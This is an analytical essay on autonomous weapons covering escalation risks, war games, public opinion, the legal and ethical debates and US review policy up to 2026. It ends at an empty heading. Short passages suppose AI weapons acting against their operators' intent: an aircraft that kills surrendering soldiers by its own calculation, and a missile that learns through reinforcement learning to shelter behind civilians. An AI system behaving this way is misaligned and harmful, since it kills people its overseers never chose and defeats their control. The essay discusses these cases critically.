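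Several things have to go wrong in the example, most importantly that the drones had permission to attack the ship. A Phalanx that destroys an incoming missile does not then attack whoever launched it. Better steering alone does not create the problem either, since a missile that dodges interceptors on its way to a target chosen by a person still needs someone to launch it. The chain depends on machines that select new targets in response to what other machines do. Governments could break it by limiting automatic fire to incoming objects, though an aircraft on a peaceful patrol can appear to be incoming.

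People can also stop fighting after the first exchange. Even the destruction of Flight 655 did not set off a wider war between the United States and Iran. Losing a drone kills nobody, which may make it easier for a government not to retaliate. RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), a commentary on a possible confrontation between the United States and Russia, argues that exaggerated forecasts have too much influence on discussion of military AI. That warning also applies to the flash war, which is easy to imagine, though nobody knows how likely it is.

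### War games with automated forces

War games are one way to look for such chains of events before they happen. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known example, in which players at RAND acted out a future crisis between forces that relied heavily on autonomous weapons. The speed of those weapons led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their weapons to show resolve, which a designer thinking only about military efficiency might not have foreseen.

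An article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan discusses the game and argues that states must now expect people to deter machines, and machines to deter one another. This is difficult because threats work on people by making them fear the consequences, while a program responds to a threat only if someone has written or trained that response into it. The opponent may not know whether anyone has.

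The game shows that sensible people can stumble into escalation with automated forces, but not how often they would. Even if each play were a fair sample of real crises, one play that ended in escalation would be statistically consistent with a true rate from 2.5 to 100 per cent. The organisers also have to decide how the imaginary weapons behave. If they assume that machines will react quickly and misread signals, the game will tend to produce both. The game is mainly useful for showing what the players do with the weapons, because the organisers do not script that part.

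In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, a later RAND study published in December 2020, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues adapted a commercial tabletop game to compare remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles in small battles between American and Russian forces. The game can help an army decide which vehicles to buy, but it starts with the battle already under way, so it cannot show whether the vehicles would have helped to start the battle.

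Wong and colleagues recommend playing more scenarios, covering both individual operations and whole conflicts. Repeated games would be more informative if half the teams had automated forces and half had ordinary ones in the same crisis, because the organisers could then compare how often each kind of team escalated. Kahn and colleagues propose laboratory experiments with teams to test whether errors also occur because commanders order their staff to trust an AI more than it deserves.

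### Missiles that evade defences

Missiles can make a crisis more dangerous without any machine choosing a target. A country that relies on its defences may feel less safe when an opponent acquires missiles that can evade them, and simple arithmetic shows why it might respond with a larger arsenal. Suppose that an interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of hitting a missile on a predictable path. If the defender fires two, the chance that both miss is:

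0.2² = 0.04, or 4 per cent

If evasion lowers each interceptor's chance to 50 per cent, the defender needs five to do as well:

0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03, or 3 per cent

Against 100 missiles, the defender would need 500 interceptors instead of 200. The opponent may then build more missiles to overcome the larger defence. If one manoeuvre defeats every interceptor of a given type, buying more of them helps little, and the defender may plan instead to destroy the missiles on the ground. That gives the opponent a reason to fire early in a crisis, before its missiles are destroyed.

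Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports a related concern from experts that RAND convened. Better sensors and faster analysis could convince a state that its enemies can find its nuclear forces, and could lead it to take drastic steps. This would happen on the attacker's side, but the mechanism is similar, since a government that doubts its protection hurries to find a replacement.

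A counterargument is that weapons able to get through defences may prevent war. A country confident that its retaliation would reach the enemy has less reason to fire first, and the enemy has less reason to attack it. RAND (2020) discusses Status-6, a Russian nuclear torpedo designed to cross the ocean and avoid anti-submarine defences by itself after an American first strike had destroyed the Kremlin. It needs some autonomy because communication under water is difficult. At the speed RAND gives, perhaps 100 kilometres an hour, it would take about 50 hours to travel 5,000 kilometres, which makes it a poor weapon for a surprise attack but possibly a good one for retaliation.

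The reply is convincing for a weapon like this torpedo, which could threaten cities but could hardly disarm an opponent. It is much less convincing for a fast missile that could dodge interceptors and destroy radars or command posts within minutes, since that missile would be as useful for a first strike as for retaliation. Its owner may intend it only for retaliation, but a country within range has to plan for both uses. Even the torpedo has a serious drawback, because a government might be unable to recall one launched by mistake.

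AI adds less to either argument than it may seem to. A missile with preset manoeuvres can also make a defence unreliable, and governments have to act on what they believe a missile can do. Kim Yo Jong's statement that nobody could avoid an attack by North Korea's new missile could help deter an invasion, or persuade South Korea to buy more interceptors, even if the missile contained no AI.

### What people say about autonomous weapons

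In December 2018 the polling company Ipsos surveyed people in 26 countries about weapons that would select and attack targets without human intervention. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch coordinated, commissioned the poll. According to Human Rights Watch (2019), 61 per cent opposed using such weapons and 22 per cent supported it. Human Rights Watch's announcement began by describing this as opposition to developing the weapons, but the 61 per cent figure is for using them. Someone could want their country to develop a weapon as a deterrent without wanting it used.

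The words "without human intervention" also cover a ship's automatic gun, though probably few respondents pictured one. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, Horowitz (2016) tested how much the way respondents imagine the weapons affects their answers. He repeated a version of a question that the political scientist Charli Carpenter had asked Americans in 2013, but asked some respondents to assume that the weapons would protect US troops or work better than the alternatives. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary.

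Carpenter had found majority opposition with her original question. In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), published on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, she criticised the new wording for prompting people to assume these benefits. Horowitz replied on the same blog, in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), that he had set out to measure the effect of context, which is different from "measuring public attitudes in a vacuum". Carpenter's question is better for finding out people's first reaction, and Horowitz's for finding out what they might accept if they believed a government's case for the weapon.

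Protecting troops is not quite the same as defence, however, since a weapon can protect them by shooting down a missile, as a Phalanx does for sailors, or by attacking a village in their place, as a robot might. Opinion can also depend on what an opponent does. *Adopting AI* (2023) cites a 2018 survey in which 30 per cent supported developing AI for war, rising to 45 per cent if adversaries were doing the same.

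Senior officers make a similar but weaker distinction. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 to rate their trust in imaginary AI systems, then converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Trust averaged 0.66 when the AI's purpose was protection, about 0.05 higher than when it was carrying out strikes. The level of autonomy mattered somewhat more, with an average of 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for those that shared control with people. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, lowering trust by 0.31 in the worst scenarios. In *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons*, Carpenter (2013) found stronger opposition among military personnel than among the general public, with active-duty troops the most opposed.

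These answers are poor predictors of what people would accept in a war. Survey respondents give up nothing by opposing a weapon, but people in a city under missile attack might care much more about whether it works than about who approves each shot. A serious accident, on the other hand, could increase opposition. Ondřej Rosendorf and three colleagues tested part of this in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, as described in Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*. People in all four countries responded similarly to information about the risk of hitting the wrong target, but whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

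## The moral and legal arguments about machines deciding to kill

The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) quotes an ICRC report that divides objections to these weapons into those "based on the limits of technology" and those "independent of technological capability". Better technology may one day overcome objections of the first kind, such as the claim that machines cannot tell soldiers from civilians. The claim that a machine's decision to kill violates the victim's dignity is of the second kind, because it would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. A further argument, that nobody could fairly be blamed for what the machine did, gets stronger as machines become more capable.

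### Telling soldiers from civilians

Critics such as the computer scientist Noel Sharkey and Human Rights Watch argue roughly as follows:

1. An attacker must direct attacks only at lawful targets and, in case of doubt, must treat a person as a civilian.
2. Telling soldiers from civilians often requires an understanding of what people are doing and why.
3. Machines lack that understanding.
4. Armed forces therefore cannot lawfully use weapons that select their own targets.

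Amanda Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, sets out Noel Sharkey's reasons for doubting that machines can tell who is a legitimate target. Sensors can detect a person but cannot reliably show whether that person is fighting, wounded or trying to surrender. Nobody has defined a civilian in terms a programmer could turn into code. Machines also lack the social knowledge that lets a soldier recognise insurgents burying their dead or children forced to carry rifles.

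Wood (2026) argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Texas National Security Review) that the law requires the people who attack, not their weapons, to distinguish soldiers from civilians. A machine's inability to do so therefore doesn't make its use unlawful, since a rifle can't do so either. Attackers must judge whether they can direct the weapon at a military target, in that particular place, without excessive harm to civilians. An anti-tank weapon that sometimes mistakes an excavator for a tank may be lawful in a desert but unlawful beside a building site.

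Simple arithmetic supports Wood but also shows why the critics worry. Suppose a drone recognises 99 per cent of enemy fighters and wrongly classes 1 per cent of civilians as fighters. On a front line with 1,000 enemy fighters and 10 civilians, it would attack 990 fighters and, on average, 0.1 civilians. In a town with 100 fighters and 10,000 civilians, the same drone would attack an average of 99 fighters and 100 civilians.

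Wood also thinks that critics ask too much of machines. The law protects soldiers who clearly express an intention to surrender, so a machine only has to recognise a white flag or raised hands. For the wounded, the legal test is what the attacker could reasonably have recognised, which is more for an infantryman clearing a trench than for a pilot passing overhead. In a civil war, where fighters may wear ordinary clothes, a machine could be programmed to hold fire until someone used a weapon. It would then spare many people whom an army may legally attack, such as a lookout or someone directing mortar fire by telephone. Wood accepts this limitation, but a commander under pressure might not.

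He is less convincing on air defence. He writes that anti-missile systems attack objects that can "by definition" only be hostile, and that military aircraft differ from airliners in speed and carry identification equipment. But a computer can mislabel an aircraft as a missile, as Patriot's did with a British Tornado whose transponder had failed. The crew of the Vincennes mistook an airliner for a fighter despite the difference in speed.

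### The bomb or the drone

Wood's main example is an enemy command centre in a city. Between five and ten civilians usually work there, including cleaners and secretaries. He supposes that the building is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. The attacker can drop a guided bomb, which would kill everyone inside, or send in an armed drone that recognises uniforms well and weapons less well. The drone would probably shoot three to five civilians, because it might mistake a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood concludes that the law would require the attacker to use the drone, because attackers must minimise civilian harm.

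One objection is that a bomb dropped on a command centre kills a secretary because she is near the target, while an autonomous drone sent to attack the centre makes her the target. Wood replies that only people carry out attacks, so in both cases the commander is attacking the command centre. The drone, in Wood's view, merely executes a process, much as a guided missile follows its program.

This reply works as long as the target is one building. It would fail if the commander released the drone over a whole district, because a district full of civilians is not a military objective and the only targets would be the individuals the drone picked. Even in the building, the commander has accepted a drone that fires on people who may be holding mops rather than weapons, although the law requires attackers to treat people as civilians in cases of doubt. A soldier who fired on the same evidence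 would have to justify doing so.

The example also assumes that someone has already weighed civilian lives against military advantage. Software might manage what Noel Sharkey calls the "easy" problem in that task, which is to choose the munition that would kill the fewest children in a school near the target. He thinks only an accountable commander can solve the "hard" problem of deciding whether the target is worth any attack near a school.

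A defender of these weapons can accept this and have the commander decide before launch. But the longer the drone searches after that, the less the commander's decision can account for who is near the target when it strikes. This is a good argument for keeping missions short and search areas small, though not for banning every weapon that selects a target.

### Whether machines could do better than soldiers

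Defenders of autonomous weapons often point out that people make terrible mistakes too. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made this the basis of a positive case, which runs roughly like this:

1. Soldiers sometimes kill unlawfully because they fear for their own lives.
2. A machine does not have to protect itself, so it can wait until the evidence about a target is better.
3. Machines could therefore kill fewer people unlawfully than soldiers do.
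4. If they did, armies would be justified in using them.

Jakob Kellenberger, then president of the ICRC, said in 2011 that engineers could program a robot to behave "far more cautiously on the battlefield" than a person. He then asked what would happen if reliable programming of this kind proved impossible.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a human mistake and draws the opposite conclusion to Arkin's. In August 2009 his US Army Ranger platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that enemy fighters were closing in, and he authorised his men to fire. They fired on the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software might have helped by flagging contradictions in the reports, but should never make the decision, because AI computes but does not judge.

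The story doesn't quite support him. An experienced leader used his judgement and got it wrong, and nothing in the story shows that a machine with the same reports would have done worse. Agreement between the sources made a false conclusion look certain, as it did when two Patriot batteries mistook an American jet for a missile.

Ramos is more persuasive when he compares settings. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. On a city street, a person at a window may be hanging out laundry or preparing to shoot. He and Wood agree the setting matters a great deal, but Ramos believes more data and computing power will never make these weapons work on a city street.

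Settling this requires comparing two risks, which Simpson and Müller (2015) call r1 and r2 in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*. r1 is the risk of unjust death that an all-human force imposes on the enemy's civilians, and r2 is the same risk from a force that includes robots. Arkin's case depends on r2 being lower than r1. Simpson and Müller add that r2 must also be as low as technology allows. Arkin expected r2 to be lower and Noel Sharkey expected the opposite, but Simpson and Müller describe most such contributions as "justifications (or assertions)" of someone's best estimate.

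Good evidence would take a lot of engagements. Suppose that soldiers wrongly attack a civilian once in every 100. If a machine were no better than that, the chance of it getting through 299 engagements without a mistake would be:

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05

The machine would therefore need about 300 engagements without a mistake, or about 470 with one, to provide reasonable evidence that it did better than the soldiers. These engagements would have to resemble the soldiers' and include enemies trying to fool the machine. Researchers would also need equally complete records for the soldiers, including the times they rightly held their fire.

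An autonomous drone may be better compared with the operator of a remotely piloted drone than with a frightened soldier. The operator is usually in no danger either and can wait just as patiently, so an autonomous drone would have to outperform that operator too, at least where the radio link works.

Deptula argues in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* that autonomous weapons can make the use of force more ethical if they are designed responsibly and used by experienced operators. *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023) objects that such accounts too often rest on idealised assumptions. The history of the Patriot missile system supports the objection, since the US Army responded to the system's automation by reducing training and assigning less experienced crews.

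Making each attack less risky for civilians might not protect them if armies attacked more often. If machines halved the wrongful deaths per attack but armies launched three times as many attacks, total wrongful deaths would rise by half.

### Who is to blame

Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that, with a sufficiently autonomous weapon, nobody would be in a position to say this. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reasons as follows:

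1. People may fight a war justly only if someone can take responsibility for the deaths they cause.
2. If a highly autonomous weapon did something that would normally be a war crime, nobody could fairly blame the programmers or the commander, and blaming the machine would make no sense.
3. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons in war.

He thinks an army owes even its enemies someone who will answer for their deaths, because otherwise it treats them like vermin. Their relatives are also entitled to know who was responsible and why.

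Sparrow imagines an uncrewed aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. He argues that no one could fairly be held responsible. The programmers may have warned the army of this danger, and once a machine learns from experience, they control it no more than parents control their grown-up children. The commander never ordered the bombing and could not have predicted it. Punishing the machine would be pointless unless it could suffer. If it could suffer as people do, its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, and the army would gain nothing morally by sending it instead of a soldier.

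Sparrow's argument concerns machines that act for reasons of their own and revise their beliefs as they learn. He wrote that weapons that only determine their own trajectory, or pursue a target to a limited extent, raise no ethical questions beyond those raised by other modern long-range weapons.

Robert Sparrow compares advanced autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who can act independently but are too young to be fully responsible. Simpson and Müller use the same comparison to argue against him. The Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in Uganda and neighbouring countries, and its leader, Joseph Kony, and the adults who helped him are plainly responsible for the killings the children carried out. It is negligent to give a lethal task to someone who is not competent to perform it, and Simpson and Müller think the same applies to a machine.

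They propose to treat robots as society treats bridges. A public authority decides how reliable a bridge must be, which they call its tolerance level. If the bridge collapses, the engineer may be to blame for using bad concrete, or a driver for taking a seven-ton lorry over a bridge with a five-ton limit. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, perhaps nobody is to blame, but building bridges is still not wrong. They argue that an army might likewise permissibly use a robot that attacked one civilian for every 100 combatants, provided that r2 was below r1 and as low as possible.

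This is a good answer to the claim that someone must be to blame for every wrongful death, but it depends on someone setting the tolerance level honestly. People who use a bridge can usually vote out the government that inspects it, while most of the civilians at risk from a weapon live in the enemy's country and have no such vote. Simpson and Müller recognise the need for regulation by governments and international bodies, and their defence is much weaker without that regulation.

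A narrower legal problem is that international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, as Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) points out in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*. Prosecutors are therefore unlikely to charge a commander whose drone kills people unforeseeably after losing its radio link. He contrasts this with the view, defended by the legal scholar Michael Schmitt, that whoever deploys a weapon remains responsible for the results and for taking precautions. The two positions are compatible, because a commander can fail to take proper precautions without committing a provable crime. A state can also owe compensation when no individual is guilty. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants enforceable duties for states and liability for the companies that build the weapons.

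A monograph from US Army War College Press (2026) recommends that the Pentagon define the human judgement it expects throughout an engagement, and stop focusing so heavily on what an operator can do after switching the weapon on. This would make it easier for investigators to identify who should have foreseen a mistake.

Even when a person approves each shot, that person may not be blamed for a mistake. Central Command found that the Patriot crew who killed two British airmen had followed procedures, and after the destruction of Flight 655, Admiral Crowe had an officer's censure withdrawn. Sparrow raised part of this problem in 2007, when he asked whether a pilot who relies on an AI program to tell friend from foe is still responsible if the program is wrong.

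### Whether a machine's decision wrongs the victim

The argument from dignity can be put like this:

1. It is wrong to kill people unless a human being has considered whether killing them is justified.
2. When a machine selects its victims, no human being has considered this.
3. The machine's use therefore wrongs them, even if they were lawful targets and it made no mistake.

Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, argues that people have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a human has judged that force legitimate "in each and every case". He thinks the law of war already implies this duty because its rules, unlike those of chess, need interpretation. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on unlawful killings, argued that the machine reduces its target to an object and removes any chance of appealing to the enemy's humanity. He added that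 the people in whose name the machine kills lose the opportunity to make a moral decision. Human Rights Watch objects to algorithms that "reduce people to data points".

The argument from human dignity does not depend on how sophisticated the technology is, as Taddeo and Blanchard note in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). That gives campaigners a reason to prefer it, because rapid change is a major problem for any ban based on today's technology, as CNAS's *Human judgment and lethal decision-making in war* (2018) warns. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* refers to the dignity argument in its subtitle, *Put Human Dignity First*.

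Some critics reply that machines do not decide anything. Israel took this position in 2018, saying that people always make the decisions, and the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that the dignity objection wrongly treats the weapon as if it decided like a human being. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) answers that what matters is the loss of a role that used to rest on human judgement. This seems right, because the dignity objection depends only on no person having considered the victim, and that could be true even if the weapon ran on a very simple circuit.

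Widely accepted weapons are a harder problem for the dignity argument. *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016) calls the moral distinction between them and autonomous weapons "illusory". Gunners who shell a wood do not consider each soldier in it, and an anti-personnel mine kills whoever steps on it. Many states have already joined a 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. Those who hold the dignity view can condemn mines too, as Sparrow did in 2007, but it is much harder for them to condemn artillery.

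Gunners decide to hit a particular place at a particular time, whereas with an autonomous weapon, as Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanization* (2023) points out, the processing of sensor data determines the exact object, time and place. Opponents of autonomous weapons might cite this difference, but it is one of degree. A commander who sends a drone into one trench for five minutes has made a decision at least as specific as that of gunners who shell a wood all afternoon.

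The argument also has an awkward implication in Wood's command centre example, where the bomb kills all the secretaries and the drone kills only some of them. If the drone violates their dignity and the bomb does not, respect for the secretaries would favour using the bomb.

Amanda Sharkey accepts that autonomous weapons are contrary to human dignity in several ways. But she finds that other weapons and technologies are too, and that "dignity" has several meanings, so she advises opponents not to rely on dignity alone. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) thinks the case for calling these weapons evil in themselves is weaker than many critics suppose, though still strong enough to support a prohibition. Dignity seems best understood as one reason against a weapon, a reason that can be outweighed if the alternative would kill many more people.

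### Three weapons compared

These arguments apply more strongly to some weapons than to others. The table compares an interceptor that destroys an unmanned missile, an attacking missile that dodges on its way to a target people have chosen, and a drone that chooses which people to attack.

| Argument | Interceptor | Dodging missile | Drone that picks out people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines cannot tell lawful from unlawful targets | Applies if the object might be a crewed aircraft | Mostly falls away, because people choose the target | Applies fully |
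| Nobody can weigh the harm to civilians properly | Applies to debris | Applies to the places where the missile might come down | Applies to everyone in the search area |
| Nobody can fairly take the blame | Weak, because people set the firing rules | Weak, because people accept the uncertain path | Weak in theory, stronger in practice |
| A machine's decision violates dignity | Falls away unless people are on board | Weak | Strongest here |
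| Machines might do better than people | Strong when only seconds remain | Hardly relevant, because no person would be steering | Possible, but needs far better evidence |

### The interceptor

An interceptor that hits an unmanned missile kills nobody directly, so the dignity argument does not apply. The requirement of distinction is also easy to meet if the object really is a missile. The dignity argument applies fully when the object may be a crewed aircraft, but better identification equipment, separate air routes and stricter firing rules would help more than a ban. Responsibility is fairly clear too, because someone wrote the criteria that classified a descending Tornado as a missile, and someone decided to use them over an area full of friendly aircraft.

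Debris is a separate problem, because it can kill civilians even when the system identifies the missile correctly. Suppose that a missile heading for a housing estate has a 50 per cent chance of killing 20 people, and that debris from an interception has a 5 per cent chance of killing two:

Without an interception: 0.5 × 20 = 10 expected deaths

With a successful interception: 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 expected deaths

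The defenders should obviously fire. If the missile is instead heading for fields, with a 1 per cent chance of killing five people, the expected number of deaths without an interception is only 0.05, and firing would double it. The right decision therefore depends on predicting where the missile will land, and that prediction is less reliable if the missile can manoeuvre.

Most people at risk from falling debris also benefit from the defence. Simpson and Müller compare a similar situation to a dam, which exposes villagers to a small risk of collapse but protects them from a larger risk of flooding. The defence is less fair if a battery protects a capital by regularly destroying missiles over one suburb. They discuss an example from the philosopher James Lenman in which one policy reduces everyone's risk equally and leaves 20 expected deaths among 20 million people. Another policy leaves only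 11, but ten of them are among one million people whose risk has risen fivefold. Many people would find the second policy unfair despite its lower total. A computer that chose where to intercept by minimising total deaths would make such trade-offs automatically, so people should decide beforehand whether they accept them.

### The dodging missile

Sparrow's remark about weapons that determine only their own trajectory fits the dodging missile well. People choose the target and can consider who is near it, and the missile's turns do not change that choice, so the arguments from distinction and dignity apply to it much as they do to any other long-range missile.

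The rule on precautions still matters, because a change of course can move the danger to different civilians. Suppose that 2 per cent of missiles come down short of the target. If planners choose a fixed path over farmland, those failures will probably harm few people. If the missile chooses its own path and a tenth of the places where it might fall are in towns, each launch has a 0.2 per cent chance of hitting a town. For 100 launches, the chance of at least one such accident is:

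1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

Planners therefore have to assess every area the missile might reach, not just its planned route. They could set a limit that stops it from turning towards towns, though this would make it easier to predict and intercept. If they launch it without such a limit, they have accepted the risk and can be held responsible for it, even though they did not choose the turn the missile made. The engineers would be to blame if they had promised that a limit would work and it failed.

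Training could also lead a missile to use civilians as cover, even if no engineer had written such a rule. If defenders in a simulation held their fire over towns to protect people from debris, reinforcement learning would favour flights over towns. Designers could prevent this by penalising those flights during training, but they would have to anticipate the problem.

A Russian attack in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 shows how a steering failure can look like a machine's decision to kill. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, operators had programmed a drone to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. Forensic analysis found that the drone had no link to an operator. It failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians, killing three. He asks who intended those deaths, since the operators had selected a category of target, not a victim.

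In the Jacobin interview *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), Sparrow doubts that this drone was fully autonomous, because people had chosen both the petrol station and the kind of object to hit. According to the published account, the drone hit an obstacle on the way to its target, as a badly programmed cruise missile might, and did not select the three civilians. The main moral questions are whether the operators could lawfully target the tanks, and whether they should have launched such an unreliable drone when people might be nearby.

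### The drone that picks out people

Here the machine's choice of target determines who dies. Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes an attack near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine about two years earlier, in which ten drones killed at least two soldiers. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said AI had identified the targets, and he said of the chosen area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead".

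If everyone in the area was an enemy soldier, the people who selected it had already done most of what the law requires to distinguish soldiers from civilians, much as artillery officers do. But a drone with a camera gets close enough to detect someone raising their hands, which a shell cannot do. Wood argues that a weapon's distance and sensors affect how well it can recognise people who are out of the fight, and so where an army may use it. By that standard, an army that sends a drone to hunt people at close range should make sure the drone can recognise a surrender, and a promise that everything will be dead suggests that the army has not done so.

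Some mistakes may also harm particular groups more than others. Human Rights Watch warns that developers' biases and choice of training data could make autonomous weapons discriminatory. A drone with a low average error rate might still often misidentify people in one region's traditional dress, and an army that tested it only in other regions would not find out.

Sparrow's original argument about blame hardly applies to a drone with fixed software, because such a drone has no goals of its own. Its commander can be held responsible for choosing the place, the time and the description of the target. In practice, though, investigators may be unable to show what happened. Castellanos-Jankiewicz notes that it may be impossible to verify what a jammed drone detected or targeted, even after the strike.

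The dignity argument is strongest here, and it supports a narrower rule than a ban on all autonomous weapons. The ICRC blog post *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (3 December 2026) calls for a specific prohibition on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. Sparrow likewise finds it hard to worry much about an anti-tank mine that can distinguish an armoured vehicle from a tractor.

Yet tanks have crews, and a machine takes no more account of them when it selects a tank than it does of an infantryman when it selects him. Dignity alone does not easily explain why machines should be allowed to select tanks but banned from selecting infantrymen. The principle of distinction explains it better, since an army tank is a lawful target by its nature, while a person holding a long object may be a soldier, a farmer or a cleaner.

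Arkin's claim would matter most for this kind of drone, because frightened soldiers do kill people whom a more patient observer would have spared. It would also be especially hard to test, because the drone often destroys itself in the attack and, if its radio link is jammed, cannot send back pictures showing whom it killed.

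## Military rules and the treaty talks

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The general law of war applies to them, and states that have joined Additional Protocol I must also check new weapons before adopting them. Most of the more detailed rules are national policy, which a government can rewrite at any time. In June 2026 the White House ordered a rewrite of the American policy, and in November a conference in Geneva failed to agree to start negotiating a treaty.

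### What binds states now

The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions govern each attack, but Article 36 of the Protocol applies much earlier, when a state develops, buys or adopts a new weapon. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Article 36 covers both a dodging missile and a vehicle-hunting drone because it applies regardless of who or what selects the target.

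Reviewers need to know where and how an army plans to use the weapon, because the same drone might pass review for use in a desert but fail for use in a town. Each government reviews its own weapons, and the Protocol does not require it to publish the result, so outsiders often cannot tell how thorough a review was or whether it took place.

The United States has not joined the Protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review when its armed forces buy or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

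### How the United States approves an autonomous weapon

The directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon. It requires three senior officials to approve certain weapons twice, in addition to the usual testing and legal review. These would include a US Army drone that searches an area for armoured vehicles and attacks them without an operator authorising the attack.

The first approval comes before formal development, which usually begins after engineers have completed a preliminary design. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree to the project. They check that the design allows commanders to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. The drone must also be designed to finish its attacks within the time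 and area its users intend. If it can't, it has to break off the attack or get an operator's input before continuing.

The drone needs a second approval before the army puts it into operational use. The under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research, and the officials now check results instead of plans. Tests must have covered realistic conditions, including an enemy who tries to fool the drone. Crews need adequate training and controls they can understand, and lawyers must have finished their review. Engineers also have to show that they can reprogram the drone quickly if it acts in unintended ways.

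A substantial change to the drone's algorithms, targets or surroundings can require both approvals again. The Congressional Research Service says that if machine learning changes how a weapon operates, the weapon must be tested again. A drone that kept learning in the field might therefore need repeated testing, which gives engineers a practical reason to freeze its software before use.

Many weapons skip the senior review. The table applies the exemptions in the Department of Defense directive to several examples.

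| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode, with a crew able to stop it | No | It defends a crewed ship against attacks that are too fast or too numerous |
| Supervised gun that protects an uncrewed boat from drones | No | The exemption extends to uncrewed vehicles on operations |
| Missile that dodges on its way to a target people chose | No | It is semi-autonomous |
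| Supervised gun that fires by itself at infantry attacking a base | Yes | The defensive exemptions cover only equipment as targets |
| Vehicle-hunting drone | Yes | It selects its own targets and is not a supervised defence |
| The same drone with an added mode that requires approval for each attack | Yes | It still has a mode intended for autonomous use |

The exemptions depend on intended use, so a drone able to attack on its own can avoid the review if the army plans to have a person approve each attack. Commanders are not allowed to use it autonomously later without first getting that use approved, but the drone itself might need little or no alteration to operate that way.

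The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". Soon after the 2023 update, no weapon seemed to have gone through the review. Breaking Defense (2023) suggested that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review, or any that did had received a waiver. Officials repeatedly declined to discuss particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) asked the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and limit its use of waivers.

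Congress now requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver and to state the reasons, the weapon involved and how long the waiver will last, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The requirement gives legislators a chance to object but does not make the Pentagon tell the public.

### What changed in 2026

The Pentagon does not appear to have published the rewrite the president ordered, so the January 2023 text is still the best guide to the approval process. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also calls for rigorous testing and keeps commanders accountable. These aims may conflict, depending on which barriers the Pentagon considers unnecessary.

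A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a hasty rewrite could lead to more friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that an enemy might trick a poorly tested American weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, so that the ally would close its bases or airspace to US forces. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had studied this risk, and whether it told allies when it brought autonomous weapons through their territory.

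Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, and an internal Pentagon memo has since set deadlines for firming up the plan (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Another memo is meant to shorten the approval process for weapons that destroy drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Many of these weapons probably skip the senior review already, because they defend bases or vehicles under supervision. For those weapons, cuts to ordinary testing would matter more than changes to the senior review.

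### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

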